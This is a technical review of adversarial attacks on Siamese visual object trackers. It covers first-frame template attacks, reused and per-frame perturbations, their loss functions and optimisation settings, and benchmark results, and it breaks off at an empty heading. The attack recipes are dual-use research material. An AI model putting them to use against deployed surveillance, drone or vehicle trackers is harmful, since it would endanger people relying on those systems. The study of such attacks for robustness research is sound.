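# Template-frame and one-shot adversarial attacks on visual object trackers

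## What does a visual tracker keep of its target, and where can an attacker interfere?

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video, given only a rectangle around it in the first frame. The object can be of any kind, and its category is not known in advance, so a tracker has to work on things that never appeared in its training data. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars, and drones that follow a person or a vehicle all use trackers.

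Researchers have studied adversarial attacks on trackers since about 2019. These attacks change a video's pixels, usually too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that the tracker loses its target or follows the wrong thing. Many alter every frame, but some alter only the first, in the expectation that a wrong stored picture of the target will spoil tracking for the rest of the video. Whether this works depends on what the tracker stores and how it uses each new frame.

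### One frame through a Siamese tracker

Most of the attacks are against Siamese trackers, which pass two images through the same neural network and compare the results. Later versions are based on SiamFC, which Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*.

Suppose the rectangle in the first frame measures 60 by 60 pixels. SiamFC adds a margin of context on every side, equal to a quarter of the sum of width and height (here 30 pixels), then crops the resulting 120-pixel square and resizes it to 127 by 127. The network turns this crop, called the template, into a grid of 6 × 6 cells with 128 features in each. SiamFC keeps only these 4,608 numbers, which represent the target's appearance, and the target's last position and size.

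Now frame 50 arrives. The tracker cuts out a second crop, the search region, centred on the place where it put the target in frame 49. The search region is about twice as wide and twice as high as the template crop, some 241 pixels square in this example, and the tracker resizes it to 255 by 255. The same network turns it into a grid of 22 × 22 cells. The comparison is then

f(z, x) = φ(z) ⋆ φ(x) + b

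where z is the template, x the search region, φ the shared network, b a constant and ⋆ cross-correlation. In plain terms, the tracker slides the small grid over the large one, and at each of 17 × 17 positions it multiplies the numbers that lie on top of each other and adds up the products. A high sum means that this part of the search region resembles the template. The distance from the centre of the map to its peak gives the target's movement since the last frame.

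A peak gives the target's position but not its shape, so SiamFC has to search at several scales to follow a target that grows or shrinks. Li, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network*, replaced the repeated search with a component from object detection that proposes boxes. Each position on the map carries several anchors, which are boxes of preset shape. Every anchor receives a score for containing the target and four numbers that correct its centre, width and height. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) followed this tracker with *SiamRPN++*, which uses a much deeper network and makes the comparison at three depths, channel by channel. With five anchors at each of 25 × 25 positions, it scores 3,125 candidate boxes in every frame. Attack studies now usually use SiamRPN++ as the victim model.

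Objects seldom move far between two frames, so before choosing a candidate, trackers lower the raw scores of those far from the centre of the search region. SiamFC does this with a cosine window, while later trackers are mostly described as using a Gaussian window, a bell-shaped weighting with the same purpose. Most anchor-based trackers also penalise a box whose size differs sharply from the previous box's.

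The window also constrains attackers. Chen, Yan and colleagues, in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*, point out that promoting the box farthest from the target would do the most damage, but the window lowers the scores of distant boxes, so an attack that relies on them may fail. In *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) tested attacks that push SiamRPN++ towards a false position. They measured precision, the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies within 20 pixels of the true one. When the false position was four to eight cells from the centre of the map, precision fell from about 91% to between 17% and 20%. At ten cells it fell only to 28.7%, and they attribute the difference to the window.

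The candidate with the best adjusted score becomes the tracker's output for frame 50. In frame 51, the tracker centres the search region on that candidate's centre, and the candidate's size determines how much of the picture the region covers.

The stored features have a weakness even without an attacker. In *Distractor-aware Siamese Networks for Visual Object Tracking*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that the features of SiamFC and its first successor separate objects from background fairly well but separate similar objects poorly. When the target is an athlete, other people in the picture also score high. In SiamRPN++, Li and colleagues found individual channels that respond strongly to cars and others that respond to people and faces. So the template's features describe a person who looks roughly like the target more than they identify the target, and in a crowded scene the search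 region already contains a plausible wrong match.

### The fixed template and the moving search region

SiamFC computes the template's features once and never changes them. Bertinetto and colleagues tried blending in the target's later appearance, but this improved tracking little. The anchor-based trackers that followed also keep the template fixed, which saves time.

The template z is a single point of failure because the tracker uses it in every comparison. Over a video of T frames, the tracker computes f(z, x₂), f(z, x₃), up to f(z, x_T), where x_t is the search region in frame t. Altering one search region directly affects one comparison, whereas altering the template affects all T − 1 of them, or 2,499 in a video of 2,500 frames. Clean later frames can't correct an altered template because the tracker never updates z.

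Tracking researchers knew that a fixed template was a weakness before anyone attacked it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SiamRPN++ still fails more often than the best trackers of an older family, which update themselves during the video, and they attribute this to the fact that its template does not adapt. Trackers that refresh the template or use a memory bank of past frames have a second source of evidence about the target, but corruption at the start of tracking can contaminate that source too.

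The search region, by contrast, changes with every frame, but each region depends on the last prediction, so errors add up. In the example above, the region extends about 120 pixels from its centre in each direction. If an attack pushes the predicted centre sideways by 3 pixels per frame while the target stands still, the target's centre leaves the search region after about 40 frames, or little more than a second of ordinary video. From then on, the tracker compares its template with crops that contain at most half of the target. Even if the attack then stops, the tracker may not recover the target from clean frames, because it is cropping the wrong part of the picture.

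Errors in size also compound. A predicted box that is too small makes the next frame's search region too small, leaving less room to find the target. The attack in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, exploits this, since part of its objective is to shrink the predicted boxes. In one of their videos, the tracker recovers its target only when the target happens to return to its earlier location.

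Trackers also lose their targets without an attack. Zhu and colleagues describe targets that leave the view and reappear outside the search region, after which the tracker fails on the frames that follow. Its scores can stay high because it settles on another object, so the output doesn't reveal the failure. They trained the tracker to produce more reliable scores and enlarged the search region step by step whenever the score dropped. Permanent loss is therefore specific to trackers that search only locally.

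An attack on the first frame can exploit both weaknesses. The altered template makes a large miss more likely in every frame, and after one large miss the search region may no longer contain the target. A low score over the whole video is not enough to tell which weakness caused most of the errors.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is an input change that an attacker computes to alter a model's output. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the target's patch in the first frame of the videos in LaSOT, a tracking benchmark, the precision of the SiamRPN++ tracker fell only from 50.2% to 49.3%. A perturbation they had optimised against the tracker lowered it to 12.2%.

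Attackers usually work under a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that any pixel value may undergo, on a scale from 0 to 255. If δ is the perturbation and δₖ its value at pixel value k, the rule reads

‖δ‖∞ = maxₖ |δₖ| ≤ ε

and the subscript gives it the name ℓ∞ (L-infinity) bound. A budget of 16, which Chen and colleagues use, allows each value to move by about 6% of the full range. It says nothing about how many values may move. A colour template of 127 by 127 pixels has 48,387 of them, and the attacker may change them all. Chen and colleagues regard such a change as imperceptible. Nakka and Salzmann work with budgets of 8 and 16. Yan and colleagues control visibility in another way, with a penalty on the overall size of the change while they train their attack, so "small" is not the same quantity in every study.

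Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the tracker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tracker's structure and weights and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. In *IoU Attack*, Jia, Song and colleagues divide black-box attacks by what remains available. The attacker may prepare a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, query the victim tracker and read its confidence scores, or see only its final decisions, which for a tracker are boxes. Their own attack needs only the predicted box. It tries several noise patterns on a frame and keeps the one that most reduces the box's overlap with the original prediction.

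Attacks also differ in their goals, which *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) defines strictly. An untargeted attack succeeds if, in every frame, the predicted box does not overlap the box that the tracker would have predicted on the clean frame. A targeted attack succeeds if the centre of the predicted box follows a path that the attacker has chosen, for instance one that leads a drone away from the person it was following. In practice, researchers use a looser standard and report how far benchmark scores fall. Benchmarks compare predictions with boxes that people drew, not with the tracker's own clean predictions, so if a tracker was already failing on a video, an attack can meet the untargeted definition without lowering the score.

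### Benchmarks and scores

Four collections of videos recur in this literature.

- OTB100 has 100 videos with an average of 590 frames, and its scores are precision, as defined above, and success, which summarises how well the predicted and true boxes overlap.
- LaSOT, by Fan, Lin and colleagues (2018), uses the same two scores on much longer material, 1,400 videos that average about 2,500 frames, of which 280 form the test set.
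- GOT-10k, by Huang, Zhao and Huang (2018), contains over 10,000 videos and tests on 420 of them, and attack studies report its average overlap and the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds one half.
- VOT2018 consists of 60 short videos, and its main score is expected average overlap (EAO), which combines the accuracy of the boxes with the number of times the tracker fails.

Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The success score is the area under a curve showing the fraction of frames whose overlap exceeds a threshold, as the threshold goes from 0 to 1. On clean video, Li and colleagues report a success score of 0.696 on OTB100 and 0.496 on LaSOT for SiamRPN++, and an EAO of 0.414 on VOT2018. Nakka and Salzmann start from an EAO of 0.340 for a tracker of the same name, so a score under attack is best compared with the clean score from the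 same study.

VOT2018's standard procedure restarts the tracker after a failure, using a new template from a later frame. If the attacker altered only the first frame of the video, the new template is clean and the attack ends. Studies of template attacks on VOT2018 seem to avoid this by attacking each new template as well. Yan and colleagues need less than 3 milliseconds to perturb one template, while Nakka and Salzmann report 9 to 15 milliseconds per VOT2018 video for the same attack, which is consistent with a new perturbation at every restart. VOT2018 results obtained this way show how quickly a tracker fails on a bad template, but not how long one altered frame keeps working. OTB100 and LaSOT provide better evidence of that because the tracker runs through each video without a restart.

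### Two meanings of "one-shot", and three kinds of attack

Two different attacks are called "one-shot". Chen and colleagues use the term for an attack that alters only the target's patch in the first frame. Nakka and Salzmann use it for an attack that leaves the template clean and adds a perturbation to every later search region, which a trained network computes once from the template. The two attacks corrupt different inputs to the tracker's comparison of template and search region, and share only the one-time computation of the perturbation.

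"One-shot" also has meanings in tracking that are unrelated to attacks. Li, Yan and colleagues say their tracker performs "one-shot detection" because it learns what to detect from a single example. Huang and colleagues use "one-shot protocol" for the rule that no object class in the training videos may appear in the test videos. The term can therefore have three different meanings in the same paper, depending on whether it describes the detector, the attack or the evaluation protocol.

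This report uses plain names for three kinds of attack. A first-frame attack alters only the frame in which the target is designated. A reused perturbation is computed once and added to every later frame. A per-frame attack computes a new perturbation for each search region, as Guo et al. and Jia et al. do.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | How often the attacker computes a perturbation | Comparison in frame t |
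|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-frame attack | The template, through the first frame | Once, before tracking begins | Once per video | f(z + δ, xₜ) |
| Reused perturbation | Every later search region | Throughout the video | Once per video | f(z, xₜ + δ) |
| Per-frame attack | Every later search region | Throughout the video | Once per frame | f(z, xₜ + δₜ) |

The reused perturbation in the middle row requires the same kind of access as the per-frame attacks. The attacker must be able to write to the whole video stream, from the second frame to the last, while the tracker is running. Because adding a ready-made pattern to an image takes almost no time, this attack can be mistaken for a lighter version of the first-frame attack, but a first-frame attacker needs access to only one image and can be gone by the time tracking starts.

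Per-frame and first-frame attacks also face different timing constraints. Guo and colleagues observe that an attacker on a live stream cannot go back to frames the tracker has already processed or see future frames. A per-frame attack must finish computing before the next frame arrives, which at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds. A first-frame attack has no such deadline if the attacker has the first image beforehand, but it must work against search regions that do not exist yet.

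Some attacks can be applied to both the template and the search regions. Yan and colleagues test their method on the template alone, on every search region, and on both together. To steer a version of SiamRPN++ along a chosen path on OTB100, Guo and colleagues tried computing a perturbation only at every tenth frame and reusing it in between. With one standard gradient method, the attack's success rate dropped from 69.6%, when they attacked every frame afresh, to 53.7%. With another, it dropped from 57.7% to 23.5%. A perturbation made for one frame evidently still has some effect on neighbouring frames, because they look alike, but loses much of it within a third of a second of ordinary video. To make a single perturbation work for a whole sequence, Nakka and Salzmann had to train for it, adding each candidate pattern to many search regions from the same video and rewarding patterns that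 misled the tracker across them.

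## How is a perturbation optimised for the first frame alone?

The earliest first-frame attack dates from 2020. Chen and colleagues had no later search regions to work with, so they ran the tracker on the first frame itself. They used one crop of the frame as the template and a larger crop in place of the later search regions. They then changed the template in small steps until the tracker ranked a wrong candidate in the larger crop above the correct one. Researchers still test attacks on the initial frame. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) runs several against SAM 2, a video segmentation model with a memory of past frames.

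Chen and colleagues' white-box attack targets only trackers with a fixed template. They expected trackers that update themselves to be even easier to attack.

### Tracking simulated in a single picture

Given the clean template z, the attacker looks for an altered template z* that solves

z* = argmin L(z, z*), subject to |zₖ − z*ₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k

with ε = 16. The work lies in choosing L, a loss that is low when the tracker is badly wrong.

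Chen and colleagues crop a search region around the target, twice the target's size, and use the tracker with the clean template to score every candidate box in it. They save a list of the candidates ranked by confidence, which has 3,125 entries in SiamRPN++. The top candidates should be very hard to displace, because the search region contains the same image of the target as the template. In later frames the target will have turned, moved or changed size, so the match will be looser. If an altered template makes the tracker lose the target in the first frame, it has a fair chance of doing so in later frames too, although the procedure doesn't check this.

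The attacker must next choose which wrong candidate to promote. Raising the second-best candidate above the best, which is enough to make an image classifier wrong, achieves almost nothing in a tracker. After the tracker corrects its anchors, many of them land on nearly the same box, and the second-best candidate is usually one of these near-duplicates. If it wins, the output hardly moves and tracking continues. Promoting the most distant candidate may also fail, because of the window penalty.

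So Chen and colleagues work on groups of candidates and promote a group from the middle of the ranking. Their batch confidence loss is

L₁ = Σ f(z*, xᵢ) over ranks 1 to 45 − Σ f(z*, xᵢ) over ranks 90 to 135

where f(z*, xᵢ) is the confidence that candidate xᵢ receives with the altered template. Minimising L₁ pushes the first group down and the second group up. The number 45 corresponds to nine positions with five anchors each, enough to cover the target's near-duplicates. Ranks 46 to 89 form a gap that the loss ignores. In SiamRPN++ the promoted candidates still belong to the top 4.3% of the list, so they need only a moderate push.

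Suppose the clean template gives the top group an average confidence of 0.9 and the middle group 0.2. The loss is then 45 × 0.9 − 46 × 0.2 = 31.3. If an altered template changes the averages to 0.3 and 0.5, the loss falls to −9.5, and a candidate from the middle group now very probably ranks first. Chen and colleagues place their attack between targeted and untargeted attacks, and this loss fits that description because it specifies a set of acceptable wrong answers without requiring a particular one.

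### Weighting the candidates

The 45 candidates in the top group are not equally harmful to the attacker. One that sits squarely on the target has to go, while one near its edge would already give a poor box. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each confidence in the first sum by a weight, which they call confidence attention:

wᵢ = 1 / (a + b · tanh(c · dᵢ)), with a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and c = 0.2

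Here dᵢ is the distance between candidate i and the best candidate. At distance 0, tanh is 0 and the weight is 1/0.5 = 2. At distance 5, tanh(1) is about 0.76, the denominator is about 1.64, and the weight is about 0.61. As the distance grows, tanh approaches 1 and the weight approaches 1/2, so a candidate at distance 0 counts up to four times as much as a remote one. The second sum, over the promoted candidates, is unweighted.

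The weight falls mostly at short distances and has halved by a distance of about 1.7. Chen and colleagues don't give a unit for the distance. The extra weight covers a useful part of the target if the unit is grid cells, each several pixels wide, but almost nothing beyond the best candidate's exact position if it is pixels.

### Moving the template's features

L₁ depends on the candidates that happen to be in the first frame. The second component ignores them. It compares the features φ of the altered template with those of the clean one, channel by channel, and rewards any difference:

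L₂ = − Σ ‖φⱼ(z*) − φⱼ(z)‖₂ over all channels j

Because of the minus sign, minimising L₂ pushes the two sets of features as far apart as the budget allows. The displaced features can also spoil matches in later frames, even though the perturbation was optimised on the first frame alone.

This loss has a weight too, the feature attention, which depends on how active a channel is on the clean template:

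w′ⱼ = 1 / (a′ + b′ · tanh(c′ · (mⱼ − m_min))), with a′ = 2, b′ = −1 and c′ = 20

where mⱼ is the mean of channel j and m_min the lowest mean among the channels. The least active channel gets a weight of 1/2. A channel whose mean is higher by 0.05 gets about 0.81, one whose mean is higher by 0.1 gets about 0.97, and the limit is 1. In effect the formula discounts the quietest channels, so that the attack spends its small budget on features that respond strongly to this particular target.

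The full objective is L = αL₁* + βL₂*, where the asterisks mark the weighted versions and β is always 1. Chen and colleagues say α is sensitive to the model and set it between 0.2 and 0.8, so the attacker needs some trial runs on each tracker to get the best results.

### When the optimisation stops

The Adam optimiser changes the template's pixels with a learning rate of 0.01, and the tracker rescores the candidates after each step. Optimisation stops after 100 steps, or earlier if the candidate now ranked first was below 45th with the clean template.

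The stopping rule is easy to satisfy because the new top candidate need only have originally ranked 46th, and such a candidate may still lie close to the target. The loop can therefore stop well before 100 steps. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happens or whether running all 100 steps would do more damage, so their results may understate what an attacker could achieve by running more steps with the same losses.

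The paper does not state whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, which makes the attack harder to reproduce. Adam typically moves each value by roughly the learning rate per step, so the effect of a rate of 0.01 depends on the scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, each step is about 2.55 levels out of 255, and a pixel can reach the limit of 16 in about seven steps. On the 0 to 255 scale, a hundred steps change a pixel by about one level. The 0 to 1 scale is more likely, because on the other scale the limit of 16 would have no effect.

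### Does the attack need the whole video?

Two later papers misdescribe the procedure. Nakka and Salzmann write that it "exploits the full video sequence" to attack the template. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says the attacker has to iterate over every frame, and calls this inefficient and impractical.

The published algorithm takes two inputs, the target crop from the first frame and the tracker. It takes its search region from the same frame and uses the same two crops in all hundred iterations. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) correctly describes it as an attack on the initial frame before tracking begins. *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the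 paper that introduced the attack, also describes it this way and lists this as a limitation, because the attack can't be used on a tracker that is already running.

The error matters because an attack that needed the whole video would work only on recordings. As published, the attack works on a live stream, provided the attacker can alter the first frame in time.

The 2021 paper also says it is almost impossible to make a tracker fail by attacking a single frame. That is plausible for a frame in the middle of a video, but the same first author had already found that attacking only the first frame can make a tracker fail.

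### What one altered frame does to five trackers

Chen and colleagues attacked SiamFC, SiamRPN (the first anchor-based tracker), two versions of SiamRPN++ with different feature networks (ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet-v2), and SiamMask. SiamMask, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in full in *SiamMask*, locates the target and also outlines it pixel by pixel. Every value is an average over five runs. Each cell lists three scores: on clean video, with random noise on the first frame's target patch, and under attack.

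| Tracker | OTB100 precision (%) | LaSOT precision (%) | GOT-10k average overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5 / 73.4 / 27.1 | 34.4 / 33.7 / 12.0 | 53.8 / 50.2 / 34.6 |
| SiamRPN | 87.6 / 83.1 / 27.8 | 42.4 / 42.2 / 10.8 | 60.8 / 56.1 / 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 91.4 / 85.0 / 33.7 | 50.2 / 49.3 / 12.2 | 65.1 / 65.0 / 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | 86.4 / 80.7 / 35.3 | 45.5 / 45.5 / 11.4 | 64.1 / 61.0 / 39.4 |
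| SiamMask | 83.7 / 83.6 / 65.0 | 46.3 / 46.0 / 34.3 | 64.4 / 64.1 / 55.6 |

The noise control rules out the explanation that any disturbance of the template would work. On OTB100, noise lowers the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 by about 6 points, while the optimised perturbation lowers it by almost 58. On LaSOT, noise has almost no effect on any of the five trackers. Chen and colleagues did not state how strong the noise was, which weakens the control.

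Success scores follow the same pattern for most trackers. On OTB100, SiamRPN falls from 66.6% to 20.4% and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 from 69.6% to 25.2%. SiamMask is the clear exception, keeping about three quarters of its precision on both OTB100 and LaSOT.

Chen and colleagues misdescribe the GOT-10k column in their text. They write that average overlap "decreased by" 64.3%, 51.3%, 61.5%, 47.9% and 86.3%, but these are the shares of the clean score that remain after the attack. The actual relative falls are 35.7% for SiamFC, 48.7% for SiamRPN, 52.1% for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, 38.5% for SiamRPN++ with MobileNet and 13.7% for SiamMask. The error makes SiamMask appear the most affected of the five trackers, when it is the least affected. The text also lists the two versions of SiamRPN++ in the wrong order.

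A second oddity in the same results is that SiamRPN and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 have identical scores under attack, 31.2% for average overlap and 26.5% for the share of frames with an overlap above one half. Their clean scores differ by more than 4 points on each measure. Both matches could be coincidences, but a copying error is at least as likely, so the OTB100 and LaSOT figures are the safer basis for comparing these two trackers.

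### Which part of the attack does the damage?

Chen and colleagues took the attack apart on one tracker and one benchmark, SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100.

| Loss | Precision (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean video) | 91.4 | 69.6 |
| Random noise | 85.0 | 64.9 |
| Confidence loss | 38.8 | 29.1 |
| Confidence loss, weighted | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| Feature loss | 38.7 | 27.7 |
| Feature loss, weighted | 34.3 | 25.6 |
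| Both losses | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Both losses, weighted | 33.7 | 25.2 |

Either loss alone causes most of the drop in precision, and using both is hardly better than using the stronger one. The weighted feature loss alone reduces precision to 34.3%. Adding the ranks, groups and distance weights lowers it by another 0.6 points, but the paper reports averages without their spread, so it is unclear whether this difference is meaningful. Weighting the channels lowers precision by 4.4 points, more than any other refinement.

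The ranking loss targets the tracker's decision in one simulated frame, while the feature loss targets the stored representation without regard to any decision, yet the two give nearly the same results. First-frame attacks therefore seem to work on this tracker because pushing the template's features in a damaging direction is enough. An attacker with only the feature network, without the part that scores boxes, could probably do almost as well, although the stopping rule in the published version still uses the scores.

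### Why does SiamMask hold up?

Chen and colleagues attribute SiamMask's resistance to multi-task learning. They argue that training the tracker to predict masks as well as boxes makes it attend to the target at the pixel level, which gives it more robust features, but they ran no experiment to isolate this effect.

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found on two datasets that models trained on several tasks at once are better at resisting attacks on the individual tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats this benefit as well explored.

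SiamMask differs from SiamRPN++ in more than its mask. According to Hu and colleagues, it compares the template and search region at one depth of the network, while SiamRPN++ compares them at three. Its map has 17 × 17 positions rather than 25 × 25, and its training data include YouTube-VOS, a collection of videos with pixel masks. The smaller map also alters the attack because, with five anchors per position, there are 1,445 candidates instead of 3,125, so ranks 90 to 135 are proportionally further down the list.

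Attacks on the search region are a more serious problem for the idea that mask training made the shared network's features robust. If it had, SiamMask should resist perturbations of the search region as well as the template. Nakka and Salzmann tested it with perturbations made for SiamRPN++, at half the budget Chen and colleagues used. Their reused perturbation lowered SiamMask's precision on OTB100 from 84.0% to 20.6%, and a per-frame attack by Yan and colleagues lowered it to 36.4%. The MobileNet version of SiamRPN++, which has no mask branch, did slightly better under the same two attacks, at 28.1% and 44.1%. SiamMask uses the same kind of feature network, a ResNet-50, as the tracker these perturbations were made for, which may have helped them transfer. Even so, SiamMask's precision should not have fallen this far if its features were generally robust.

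The mask might protect the output more directly. SiamMask picks its mask at the position with the highest score, so a corrupted ranking leads to the wrong position. But each position predicts a mask for its entire candidate window, so if the chosen position is only a few cells off, the window still contains the target and the mask may outline it correctly. In one of the two variants that Hu and colleagues describe, a box around the mask also sets the next search region, which would bring the search back to the target. In the other, the box branch sets the search region, and the mask can improve only the reported result. Chen and colleagues don't say which variant they attacked.

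None of this refutes the multi-task explanation. Testing it would require training the same tracker on the same data with and without the mask loss, then attacking both versions.

### Is SiamFC robust because it is simple?

Chen and colleagues also find SiamFC surprisingly robust on OTB100 and LaSOT, which they attribute to underfitting. SiamFC resembles a SiamRPN with a single anchor, and they argue that it is harder to mislead because it is too crude to locate the target accurately.

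Whether SiamFC is robust depends on the score. On OTB100 it keeps 35% of its clean precision, less than either version of SiamRPN++ (37% and 41%). But its success score falls only from 57.8% to 32.3%, so it keeps 56%, compared with 31% to 40% for the three trackers with anchors and no mask. On LaSOT, SiamFC does better than those three on both scores.

The gap between the two scores suggests a simpler reason. Anchor-based trackers compute the box's width and height from the corrupted template, so the attack can distort its shape as well as its position. SiamFC only rescales the first frame's rectangle, and a box of roughly the right size may overlap the target even when its centre is well off.

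The attack is also poorly suited to SiamFC. The paper gives one set of rank limits for all trackers, and SiamFC has only 289 candidates. If Chen and colleagues used the same limits, they pushed down the top 16% of SiamFC's candidates and promoted others from the middle third, which is much less selective than their attack on SiamRPN++.

SiamFC is vulnerable to attacks built for it, but much less so to perturbations made for SiamRPN++. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, trained a network against SiamFC and perturbed every search region. Precision on the same 100 videos dropped from 0.72 to 0.18 and the success score from 0.53 to 0.15. Because they altered every frame, these results aren't directly comparable with those of a first-frame attack, but they show that underfitting gives SiamFC no general protection. The reused SiamRPN++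 perturbation that severely degraded SiamMask lowered SiamFC's precision only from 76.2% to 74.7%, which Nakka and Salzmann attribute to SiamFC's different feature network and lack of anchors.

### The same idea on drone video

Jiang and Yin (2023), in *Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking*, adapted the method to drone video, where the camera's height makes targets vary widely in size. They still compute one perturbation per video from the template and a search patch in the same frame, and they keep its weighted feature loss and weighted confidence loss.

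They add a background disturbance loss, which makes the tracker take the target's surroundings into account so that background features interfere with the match. They also add a total variation loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This smooths the perturbation so that the altered image looks more natural.

Precision fell from 79.3% to 25.6% for SiamRPN and from 79.8% to 54.7% for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The drop for SiamRPN++ is much smaller than on OTB100, where the same kind of tracker kept little more than a third of its precision. The cause is uncertain because both the videos and the losses differ. In a breakdown by type of difficulty, low-resolution videos showed the largest drop, with the success score falling from 42.3% to 12.0%.

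The new losses contribute little to the damage. For SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the best single loss lowered precision to 57.4%, pairs of losses lowered it to between 55.6% and 59.4%, three together to 54.5%, and all four to 54.7%. The 2020 attack corresponds to one of these pairs, and whichever it is, the added losses account for at most about 5 of the 25 points lost. Jiang and Yin also compared their method with two general-purpose attacks, FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and C&W, which optimises over many. On SiamRPN, the new attack lowered precision to 25.6%, far below the 47.9% reached by C&W, but on SiamRPN++ the difference was under 5 points.

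Their results also bear on a third explanation from 2020. Chen and colleagues thought SiamRPN was especially vulnerable because its final layers have too many parameters to train fully. On drone video it was again the weakest tracker, and the attack did less damage to two related trackers. DaSiamRPN, Zhu and colleagues' tracker, has broadly the same design but is better trained to handle similar-looking objects. It fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. SiamRPN++, which has a leaner final stage, fell from 77.4% to 42.6% when used with AlexNet, the small feature network that SiamRPN normally uses. Both results fit the explanation, though each tracker also differs from SiamRPN in other ways.

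*Only Once Attack* (2023) also perturbs only the initial template, and is motivated by the claim that earlier attacks of this kind were too weak. The figures for SiamMask, and for SiamRPN++ on drone video, support this claim. All of these attacks except *Only Once Attack* are known to run a new optimisation for each video, and the obvious way to make them faster is to replace that optimisation with a trained network.

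## Can a trained network produce the perturbation in milliseconds?

Optimising a new perturbation for every video takes up to a hundred passes through the tracker each time. Alternatively, an attacker can train a generator network once, on thousands of videos, and then use it to turn any template into a perturbation in a single forward pass, which takes a few milliseconds. However, the best-documented generators that alter only the template do moderate harm, while a generator of almost the same design does severe harm when the attacker adds its output to the search regions instead.

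### Training once instead of optimising each time

Chen and colleagues look for the best altered template for one target. Training a generator means looking for network weights θ that work well on average over many targets:

θ* = argmin E[ L(z + G(z; θ), x₁, …, x_N) ]

where G is the generator, E the average over the training videos, and x₁ to x_N are search regions from the same video as the template z. The tracker's own weights stay fixed.

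Besides being faster, a generator can be trained on real later frames, in which the target has turned or changed size, rather than on the first frame alone, so it can learn which perturbations keep working. During an attack, however, it produces its perturbation from the template in a single pass, without checking whether the tracker is misled, whereas an optimiser rescores its candidates after every step and adjusts them.

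### Cooling the target's score

The cooling-shrinking attack of Yan and colleagues uses a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a coarse summary and then expands it back to full size. They trained it on GOT-10k to attack SiamRPN++, using one template and up to 15 search regions from the same video at each step. Unlike many generators that attack image classifiers, it was trained without a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell altered images from clean ones. Yan and colleagues argue that a plain penalty on the size of the change serves the same purpose and is easier to train with.

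The attack first runs the tracker on clean input and marks the candidates that probably contain the target. The cooling loss acts on these candidates only:

L_C = (1/N) max(f₊ − f₋, −5)

where f₊ is a candidate's raw score for "target" and f₋ its raw score for "background". Minimising L_C lowers the first and raises the second. The limit of −5 stops the training from pushing further once the background score leads by 5, at which point the tracker gives the candidate a probability of about 0.7% of being the target. Without such a limit, the loss could go on falling and the perturbation could grow too strong.

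The shrinking loss acts on the same candidates but changes their shape:

L_S = (1/N) max(R_w, −5) + (1/N) max(R_h, −5)

Here R_w and R_h are the tracker's corrections to the width and height of an anchor. SiamRPN++ multiplies the anchor's width by exp(R_w), so a correction of −0.7 roughly halves that width. The complete objective is 0.1 L_C + L_S + 500 L₂, where L₂ penalises the size of the perturbation.

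Yan and colleagues trained two template generators, one with the shrinking loss and one without. The generator trained without it degraded tracking more on both benchmarks where they compared the two.

| Score of SiamRPN++ | Clean | Cooling loss only | Cooling and shrinking losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success (%) | 69.6 | 52.7 | 57.8 |
| OTB100 precision (%) | 91.4 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| LaSOT success (%) | 49.6 | 39.3 | 44.1 |
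| LaSOT normalised precision (%) | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.8 |

Normalised precision measures position error relative to the size of the true box. On VOT2018, the template attack lowered EAO from 0.414 to 0.123. The results Yan and colleagues report for their template attack come from the cooling-only generator, so "cooling-shrinking" is a poor name for that attack.

For search regions, adding the shrinking loss helps the attack, lowering the tracker's success score on OTB100 from 50.6% to 34.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of misleading the tracker through one altered template. They say the generator already struggles to balance the cooling loss against the size penalty, and adding another loss makes training worse. They report only one set of weights, in which the shrinking loss counts ten times as much as the cooling loss, so a smaller weight might have avoided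 the harm to the template attack.

With the cooling loss alone, altering one template (52.7%) did almost as much damage as altering every search region (50.6%), so most of the large gap between the two attacks on OTB100 comes from the shrinking loss.

The generator looks weak compared with per-video optimisation. It leaves SiamRPN++ with 71.3% precision on OTB100, whereas Chen and colleagues' per-video attack left it with 33.7%. However, Chen and colleagues allowed a perturbation budget of 16, while Yan and colleagues set no fixed budget and relied on the size penalty. When Nakka and Salzmann reran the template generator with limits of 8 and 16, precision was 80.9% and 79.3%. Doubling the limit made little difference, probably because the penalty already kept the perturbation small.

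### Other losses for the template

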